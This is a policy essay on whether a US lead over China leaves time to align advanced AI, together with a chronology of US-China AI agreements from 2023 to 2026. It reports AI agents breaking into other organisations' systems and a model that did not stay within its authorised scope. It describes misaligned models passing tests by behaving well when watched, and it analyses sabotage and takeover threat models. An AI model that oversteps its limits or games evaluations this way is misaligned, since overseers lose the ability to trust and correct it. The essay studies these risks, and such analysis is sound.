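Aschenbrenner (2024) described controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but "solvable problem". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he suggested that solving it might require a six-month delay at a critical moment, or a large share of the computing power that would otherwise go into making AI more capable. He argued that a country with a two-month lead would be too close to its rivals to do this, but one with a two-year lead could use part of that lead.

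He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could become permanent. Late Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. With superintelligence, a secret crash programme might give the cheat a decisive lead. He expected a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

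Amodei is more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he would use the time to run laboratories better, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them. But he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake, and he supports limits on chip sales and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

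Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes closer to the belief that one side can manage the danger. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that well-built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He also asked Washington to pursue coordination with Beijing, so the disagreement is over how much depends on cooperation.

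Bessent's version of this belief is the simplest, though when he told CNBC in November 2026 that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence, he was talking about cyberattacks, not the control of superintelligence. In the same interview he said China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

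The nearest Chinese counterpart to this belief is confidence that the state can control companies. Chen Yixin's call for more AI under tighter supervision reflects that confidence. Some influential people in China have also opposed restraint. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) cites a report in *The Economist* that named among them the science minister, Yin Hejun, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI. Beijing could probably stop a Chinese laboratory faster than Washington could stop an American one, but officials would still have to find out that the laboratory's AI was dangerous.

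### How long the lead is

Estimates of the American lead in AI depend on what one compares. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites another Epoch finding, that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by seven months on average. That figure is based on public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap.

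Chinese laboratories also save time by following American ones. For example, they can train their models on an American model's answers, a method called distillation. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

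Suppose the leader wants to spend its lead on safety but stay at least three months ahead. If the rival keeps up its normal pace, the leader can spend the following.

| Lead | Months | Months available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Over the best open models | 4 | 1 |
| Over Chinese models, by release date | 7 | 4 |
| Over Chinese models, counting unreleased American ones | 9 | 6 |
| Over Chinese models that could not follow American ones | 13–14 | 10–11 |
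| Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" | 24 | 21 |

A country with a seven-month lead could stop AI development for four months or continue at half speed for eight. Either way, its safety researchers would get four more months than if it had kept going at full speed. For a team of 1,000, that is about 330 person-years. If AI assistants made the team ten times as productive, it could use those months to do work that would otherwise take more than three years, though the rival's assistants might also be speeding up the rival's progress.

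A four-month lead is shorter than the six months Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary, and much shorter than Amodei's year or two. The lead is also too short by Amodei's own estimate. He wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A one-year delay would use up that entire lead if China carried on as before. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) notes that Amodei acknowledges this limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

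Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the gap is far wider. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international slowdown. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and because the American lead is "nowhere near that long", he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

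His group's model also suggests that some measures that look like major sacrifices gain little time. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". Lifland's median estimate is that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei's proposed law would ban a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

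ChinaTalk makes the best case that the United States could still slow down alone. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China as well. If Chinese laboratories advanced half as fast without new American models to learn from, the four months in the example would become eight, which is enough for Aschenbrenner's delay but not for Amodei's. ChinaTalk argues that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

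An easier option is for American companies to keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. Chinese laboratories would then have less to copy, so the American lead might even grow. But AI's capabilities would grow just as fast inside American laboratories, where people might first lose control.

Theft could also end the lead overnight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, while only level five would keep out the best-equipped state spies. If spies stole the leading model after its owner had spent months making it safe, the rival would catch up and could train the safeguards out of its copy. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft and made much tighter security a condition of his plan.

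### An aligned leader with an unaligned rival

Even if the leading country had enough time to make its own AI safe, its rival would still be building another system. If each project had an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%. Cutting the leader's risk to 1% would lower the total to about 11%, nearly all of it from the rival's project. If the leader's AI could then prevent half of the disasters that the rival's project would otherwise cause, the total would fall to about 6%.

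Alignment at home is worth a great deal, but the remaining danger depends on how well a country can defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders will have the advantage in the areas that matter most. An engineered disease can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure, and flaws in the software that runs power grids and water systems may go unrepaired for years. Defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Amodei may be right that safe AI would be the best defence available, but it could still be a poor one.

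The leader could also give its alignment methods to the rival, which would have to trust them and take the time to use them. A rival that was behind and in a hurry might refuse. The leader could instead force the rival to stop, but only with a decisive advantage. Brakel expects that China and Russia would probably attack first to avoid permanent American domination, as trailing players in Intelligence Rising sometimes did.

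Aschenbrenner's late offer of a deal is meant to prevent this. But China would have to rely on an American promise not to interfere, at a time when it could no longer punish the United States for breaking that promise. His plan therefore also depends on an agreement between rivals, and they would negotiate it when the weaker side was most afraid and had the least reason to trust the other.

Even perfect alignment would leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one is a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are the misuse of obedient AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. They add that the first AGI might be safe and a later one not, so a country would have to solve alignment again for each more capable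 system.

### How the leader would know

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain what testing can do. A developer has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as its safety range stays above its capability frontier. Testing helps it estimate both, but a warning is useful only if the developer can stop.

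This supports Aschenbrenner on one point, because a country that is far ahead can act on a bad test result without falling behind. But if racing for that lead makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before the next ones arrive. A country could gain a lead of several months this way and still have less time for safety work than if nobody had raced.

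According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests let OpenAI find the fault and act on it, but they also showed that a leading American laboratory could not yet rely on its newest model to stay within its instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States is close to solving alignment.

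A better result next time would be weaker evidence than this failure, because capable systems can often recognise tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned model passes 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 60% of the time by behaving well during the test. If a developer initially thinks the two are equally likely, a failure lowers the chance that the model is aligned to 11%, but a pass raises it only to 61%. Repeating the same test would add little if the misaligned model recognised it every time.

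The companies hope that AI will do much of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher as capable as a human, though it disbanded the team in 2024. Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people supervise AI, and Anthropic published results from automated alignment researchers in August 2026. This is the most plausible way to get a lot of safety work done during a short lead.

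Automation helps most with problems where people can check the answer, such as finding a flaw deliberately planted in a model. Nobody can check in the same way whether a superintelligent system would remain obedient once it could no longer be stopped. A misaligned AI doing the research might also produce convincing but wrong work. The August 2026 results are therefore evidence about how fast some of the work can go. Only GPT-6.1 Astra bears directly on whether a country has succeeded, because it is evidence about whether a finished model does as it is told. Writing about such plans, Lifland said he doesn't expect researchers to work out with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two.

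### Threatening to sabotage the rival

A state that doesn't trust its rival to be careful or to keep its promises could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They expect that rivals would disable any bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and that no state would try because it would know this.

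A state could begin attacking a rival's AI laboratory by spying on its staff, then secretly sabotage its training runs, openly attack its data centres or their power supply with malware, and finally bomb the data centres. Secret sabotage is easy to hide because training often goes wrong anyway. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long as building them above ground, and an enemy could attack them during construction.

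The earlier example gives an idea of how credible the threat of sabotage has to be. With a 5% risk from a single racer, racing alone was worth 0.45 to a state and joint restraint was worth 0. If sabotage always stopped the project in time and left the state with a payoff of −1, the state would give up racing alone if it thought the chance of sabotage was above 31%.

But the rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the same example, its best alternative is to join the race, which is worth −1.0. If sabotage had more than a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as losing control (−10), the rival would do better to race. The threat is therefore weakest where escalation is most likely, and it would be very dangerous for two nuclear powers to bomb each other's data centres.

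Others regard the same incentive as a danger. Aschenbrenner predicted that the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous" and thought a long American lead was the way to avoid it. Brakel fears the incentive could bring the world to the edge of nuclear war. A state would also have to notice in time that its rival was close to a breakthrough, which would be difficult if the breakthrough came from a better algorithm rather than a huge new data centre. Secret sabotage could backfire, because corrupting a model's training data to weaken it might instead make the model harder to control.

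Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence doesn't require lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". That is still demanding, because each government has to believe that very powerful AI is possible and threatening, and that the other believes this strongly enough to risk a war. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would neither make a deterrent threat convincingly nor take one seriously.

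A government that is sure its rival will align its AI has as much reason for sabotage as one that fears the AI will escape control, because an obedient superintelligence would be a formidable weapon in enemy hands. Deterrence could therefore work between governments that disagree about alignment, while restraint based only on a fear of uncontrolled AI could not easily do so. Under deterrence, a country that had solved alignment alone would also be no safer from attack.

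To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals make clear which acts would provoke which response, accept inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary commercial service, and agree not to fortify their data centres. These are forms of arms control, and rivals who could agree on all of them could probably agree on some direct limits too. The threat of sabotage would give them a reason to comply.

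### When confidence is convenient

Leaders who have decided to race need to believe their country can control the AI it builds. Otherwise they would have to tell themselves, and perhaps voters, that they were risking everyone's lives to stay ahead. The belief may still be true, but their need for it is a reason to ask what evidence supports it.

Aschenbrenner argues carefully that a treaty would be unstable. His plan also requires alignment to be achievable in the time a lead provides, and the case for that is weaker. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the forecasts, Dubach judges that research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. *Situational Awareness* may also have encouraged the race it predicted. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on Nathan Sears, argues that describing AI as a struggle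 for national survival makes that struggle more likely. Optimism about alignment has a similar effect, because a government that thinks the risk is low enough can draw a more worried one into the race.

Amodei gives readers somewhat more to judge by. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and the company has accepted some delay and admitted outside evaluators. But a promise to stop is hard to assess unless the company says what evidence would make it stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks, much as Katzke and Futerman do, why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to dominate the country's rivals.

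Confidence that one country can solve alignment alone is more credible when the person who holds it names a level of risk, explains how long the safety work should take, and does not shorten that estimate when the lead turns out to be short. The same reasoning should also apply to other countries. If alignment is an engineering problem that a capable team can solve in a year, a Chinese team with a year's lead could presumably solve it too. Americans would still have reason to fear Chinese domination, but much less reason to fear that China would lose control. Someone who trusts American engineers and expects Chinese ones to fail has to explain the difference. Aschenbrenner argues that China might be less cautious. But he also expected the United States to race "no holds barred" if its lead were only two months, so by his own account caution depends on the size of the lead as well as on who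 holds it.

A lead is useful even to people who reject the idea that one country can solve alignment alone, because it lets a country pause first without immediately falling behind. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American laboratories resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Aschenbrenner would use the lead first and negotiate afterwards. If alignment takes longer than the lead lasts, the United States would then be negotiating after using up the time it needed for a pause.

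## What the United States and China have agreed, 2023 to 2026

If fear of losing control of AI gives rivals a reason to cooperate, their agreements should address that danger specifically and go further as evidence of it grows. Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China went from having no official talks on AI to promising a regular dialogue, with a year of silence in between. Most of what they agreed concerned war or misuse.

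| When and where | What they agreed | Danger it addressed | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | A declaration, with 26 other countries and the European Union | Misuse and problems of control | Nothing |
| November 2023, Woodside | To hold official talks | Advanced AI in general | Nothing |
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing concrete | Each side raised its own worries | Nothing |
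| November 2024, Lima | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | War | Very little |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start talking again | Powerful models in the hands of non-state actors | Nothing |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | "Risks and benefits", and incidents | Some embarrassment, if the channel opens and they use it |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions, according to Bessent | War | Nothing in writing |

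None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. It was the first agreement of this period and the plainest about loss of control. The declaration traced the risks of the most capable models to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and warned of catastrophic harm. The signatories promised to study these risks and cooperate on them, but the declaration did not require laboratories to change their practices.

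Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the capitals, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The talks took place at a Geneva hotel in May 2024. Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024), which relied on two unnamed American officials, describes a cordial meeting of about nine people from each country. Both delegations wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The Americans gave a long presentation on testing and monitoring AI and objected to Chinese misuse of it. The Chinese objected to export controls and limits on investment. The two sides reached no concrete agreement and set no date for another meeting.

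Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a harsher account two years later. They remembered the Chinese delegation dismissing runaway AI as academic and quickly turning to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two accounts are compatible, but both come from Americans. The administration was defending the talks against critics at home in 2024, and by 2026 people had reason to explain why the talks had achieved so little.

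The choice of delegates also suggests that the two governments wanted different things. The head of the US AI Safety Institute led the American presentation, while the senior Chinese official ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Bloomberg that the meeting seemed to be about managing relations with Washington for China, and about managing AI risk for the United States. The Chinese delegation attended even though Washington announced on the day of the talks that it would quadruple tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics took this as a sign that Beijing had its own worries about AI. But if Sheehan was right, China would probably have attended whatever it thought of the danger.

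In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", and it is still the most specific promise about AI that both governments have put in writing. China conceded slightly more, because it had not previously stated this policy in public, whereas the United States had adopted it in 2022. But neither side gave up a weapon or accepted inspections, and a country could keep the promise while racing to build superintelligence.

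### The gap in 2025 and the alarm over Mythos

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they preferred a hands-off approach and did not seem particularly interested. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. Cooperation had stopped because of an American election, while AI was becoming more capable and the evidence of danger was growing.

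Discussion of AI between the United States and China resumed after Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. However, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI.

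On 14 May, during the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are gonna start talking" to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent*, 2026). He was talking about theft and misuse, which two governments can agree to prevent even if both are certain that they can control the models themselves.

Bessent added that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, whereas the shared-interest argument implies that the danger should lead rivals to negotiate whoever is ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he also intended to write American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". That offer was unlikely to appeal to Beijing.

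The summit produced little on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists the American account of the results, including aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but nothing on AI. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, saying the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

Reuters reported on 21 July that officials were planning a formal dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda for the next summit. Intellectual property is a matter of competition, and the White House had complained in April that Chinese actors were copying American models on an industrial scale. Chinese commentators were suspicious too, and said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

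### The incident channel

Over the summer, companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the talks turned to AI incidents. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The meeting was part of a round of trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges on AI candid, in-depth and constructive.

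Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes it in the seventh item. The two sides would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

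The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses almost the same wording as the Chinese list, judging by the quotations in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese list has "AI", and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The published terms don't define an incident or mention systems that escape human control.

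Xi spoke of human control of AI at the White House. He also called for joint work to prevent misuse and abuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Before the summit began, Trump had ruled out discussing the pace of AI development. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that a few weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down, to keep the country ahead of China.

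A government that used the channel to report a serious incident would be admitting that one of its companies had made a mistake, and might reveal how capable that company's newest system is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Ten days in November

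On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. This was the closest the American side came in 2026 to making loss of control a subject for the talks. A shared danger should encourage this sort of exchange, but a company could use better testing methods without slowing development.

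The next week, on 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, one of two moves that week against China's position in AI. The declaration calls for joint action against the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology but does not name China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

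The Commerce Department also tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, though Tseng dates the rule a day earlier. The rule is meant to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, where they can rent computing power they aren't allowed to buy. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy under licence. Bessent said there had been few orders for it because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips.

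Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Xinhua gave a broader and much vaguer account than Bessent's, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

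The understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, so it could go further than the Lima statement. But in the same interview Bessent spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of "major" military actions, and a drone strike might count as the first but not the second. It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless someone set clear limits first. Seven weeks before the meeting, the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which could probably carry out most of its plans without breaking the agreement as Bessent described it.

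Trump told reporters that there would be "joint guardrails" but also that "whoever wins SI wins". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as open to moderate regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Any slowdown large enough to matter would probably lower the value of American AI companies, so this condition rules out most of what advocates of restraint want.

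### Whether the channel works

The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that the two sides were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. This is the latest known report on the channel's status, so it could have opened by early December. However, neither Trump nor Bessent is quoted in Shenzhen as announcing that it had.

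It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Officials had talked about AI in September, before the leaders formally created the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed it in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other and share testing methods. Frudd, VOA and Reuters mention no result on either point in their accounts of the meeting.

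A working channel would need designated people and agreed rules as well as a phone line. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were who would sit at each end and whether the text would define an incident: "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

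Neither government can yet count on being told about AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to report them. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines for reporting and doesn't oblige them to notify regulators. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

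China's government has more power over companies, but it divides the work among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. Delo also reports that Beijing has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Laboratories could still build and use such models under these limits.

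Warnings between rivals also face practical problems that neither law nor money would quite solve. A government cannot warn its rival about an incident that its own companies have not noticed. OpenAI, for example, at first failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. And if relations are bad enough, the rival may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

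### Did the danger bring them together?

Evidence of danger seems to have influenced the White House in 2026, when it changed course in the weeks after Mythos appeared. Better relations with China cannot fully explain the change, because Trump and Xi had already eased their trade dispute in the autumn of 2025 and official talks on AI did not follow. Sullivan, whose advice the administration had ignored, also attributed the change to Mythos.

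Mythos frightened governments mainly because it could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. That is a reason to fear whoever uses the model, which explains why Bessent spoke of non-state actors. Loss of control played a larger part in the September agreement, which followed incidents where agents did things their developers had not intended. Even so, the stated purpose of the channel is to stop an incident or misunderstanding from growing into a national security crisis. Each government wants to know when an incident is caused by a runaway agent and is not an attack. A mild loss of control has become a shared concern largely because it might start a conflict.

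Cooperation between the United States and China has not consistently grown with the evidence of risk. The two countries signed their clearest statement on loss of control, the Bletchley Declaration, in 2023, when AI agents could do very little. They held no official talks in 2025, when agents could do much more. Who was US president mattered at least as much as the evidence. Texts since Bletchley have also become less specific about control, though comparing them with a declaration by 28 countries may be unfair, because governments often sign principles in a large group that they would not accept alone with a rival.

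### A first stage or cheap talk

Supporters of the talks can point out that arms control has started with small steps before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. Limits on missile defences followed in 1972. Rivals who have never discussed a danger can't start with its most sensitive part. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation.

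In 2026 the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the supply-chain declaration, the chip restrictions and a spying scandal around the former head of Nvidia, all of which came shortly before the meeting.

Sceptics would call most of this cheap talk, the game theory term for statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. The hotline precedent also supports them, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than 20 years after 1963. Both governments gain from a channel even if they intend to race as hard as they can, since neither wants an accident to start a war. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is not so far behind the United States that it has stopped believing it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI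 was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

A channel that makes racing safer doesn't by itself establish restraint, and it might even make racing slightly more attractive. In the earlier worked example, racing alone at a 10% risk of disaster had an expected value of −0.1, so a state preferred joint restraint. If better communication cut that risk to 8%, the expected value would rise to 0.12, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A hotline probably wouldn't reduce the risk by that much, and having fewer accidental wars would be worthwhile anyway.

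The chip restrictions fit the sceptical view better, though not perfectly. Washington was limiting how fast its rival could develop AI while urging its own companies on. A president who feared losing control might also restrict China's chips, either to buy time for safety work or to have something to trade later. But such a president would also have a reason to slow American laboratories, which Trump has refused to do. The restrictions also make a later bargain harder, because they confirm Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is a trap and push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which American officials could not count or withhold.

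So far the evidence favours a narrow version of the hopeful view. Partly in response to a real danger, the two governments have begun to cooperate against accidental conflict and misuse, but not on restraint. Either government could have accepted everything it has agreed to without believing that AI could escape everyone's control.

### What would tell them apart

Opening the channel would be weak evidence that the governments are serious, because both cautious and reckless rivals would want one. How they first use it would be better evidence. If they are serious, each should sometimes report an accident in its own laboratories before the other side or a newspaper discovers it. If they use it only to make or answer accusations, the sceptics are probably right.

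A channel meant only to prevent war could define an incident in a way that excludes a model resisting correction inside a laboratory, because the model has not attacked anybody. Two governments that feared losing control would want to hear about such a model early, while the developer could still stop it. They would also need to pass the reporting laws that Triolo described and pay for people who can understand the reports.

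The decisive test of whether a fear of losing control drives these agreements would be a promise that one side could gain by breaking. For example, both might agree to stop training any system that had escaped its controls until outside experts understood why. A laboratory that secretly continued would get ahead, so each government would need a way to check on the other and would have to impose the rule on its own best companies. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It would be reasonable to expect that meeting to produce a date for the next round and a named office at each end of the channel. A limit on training would be a surprise, and it would be the first agreement between them best explained by a fear of losing control.
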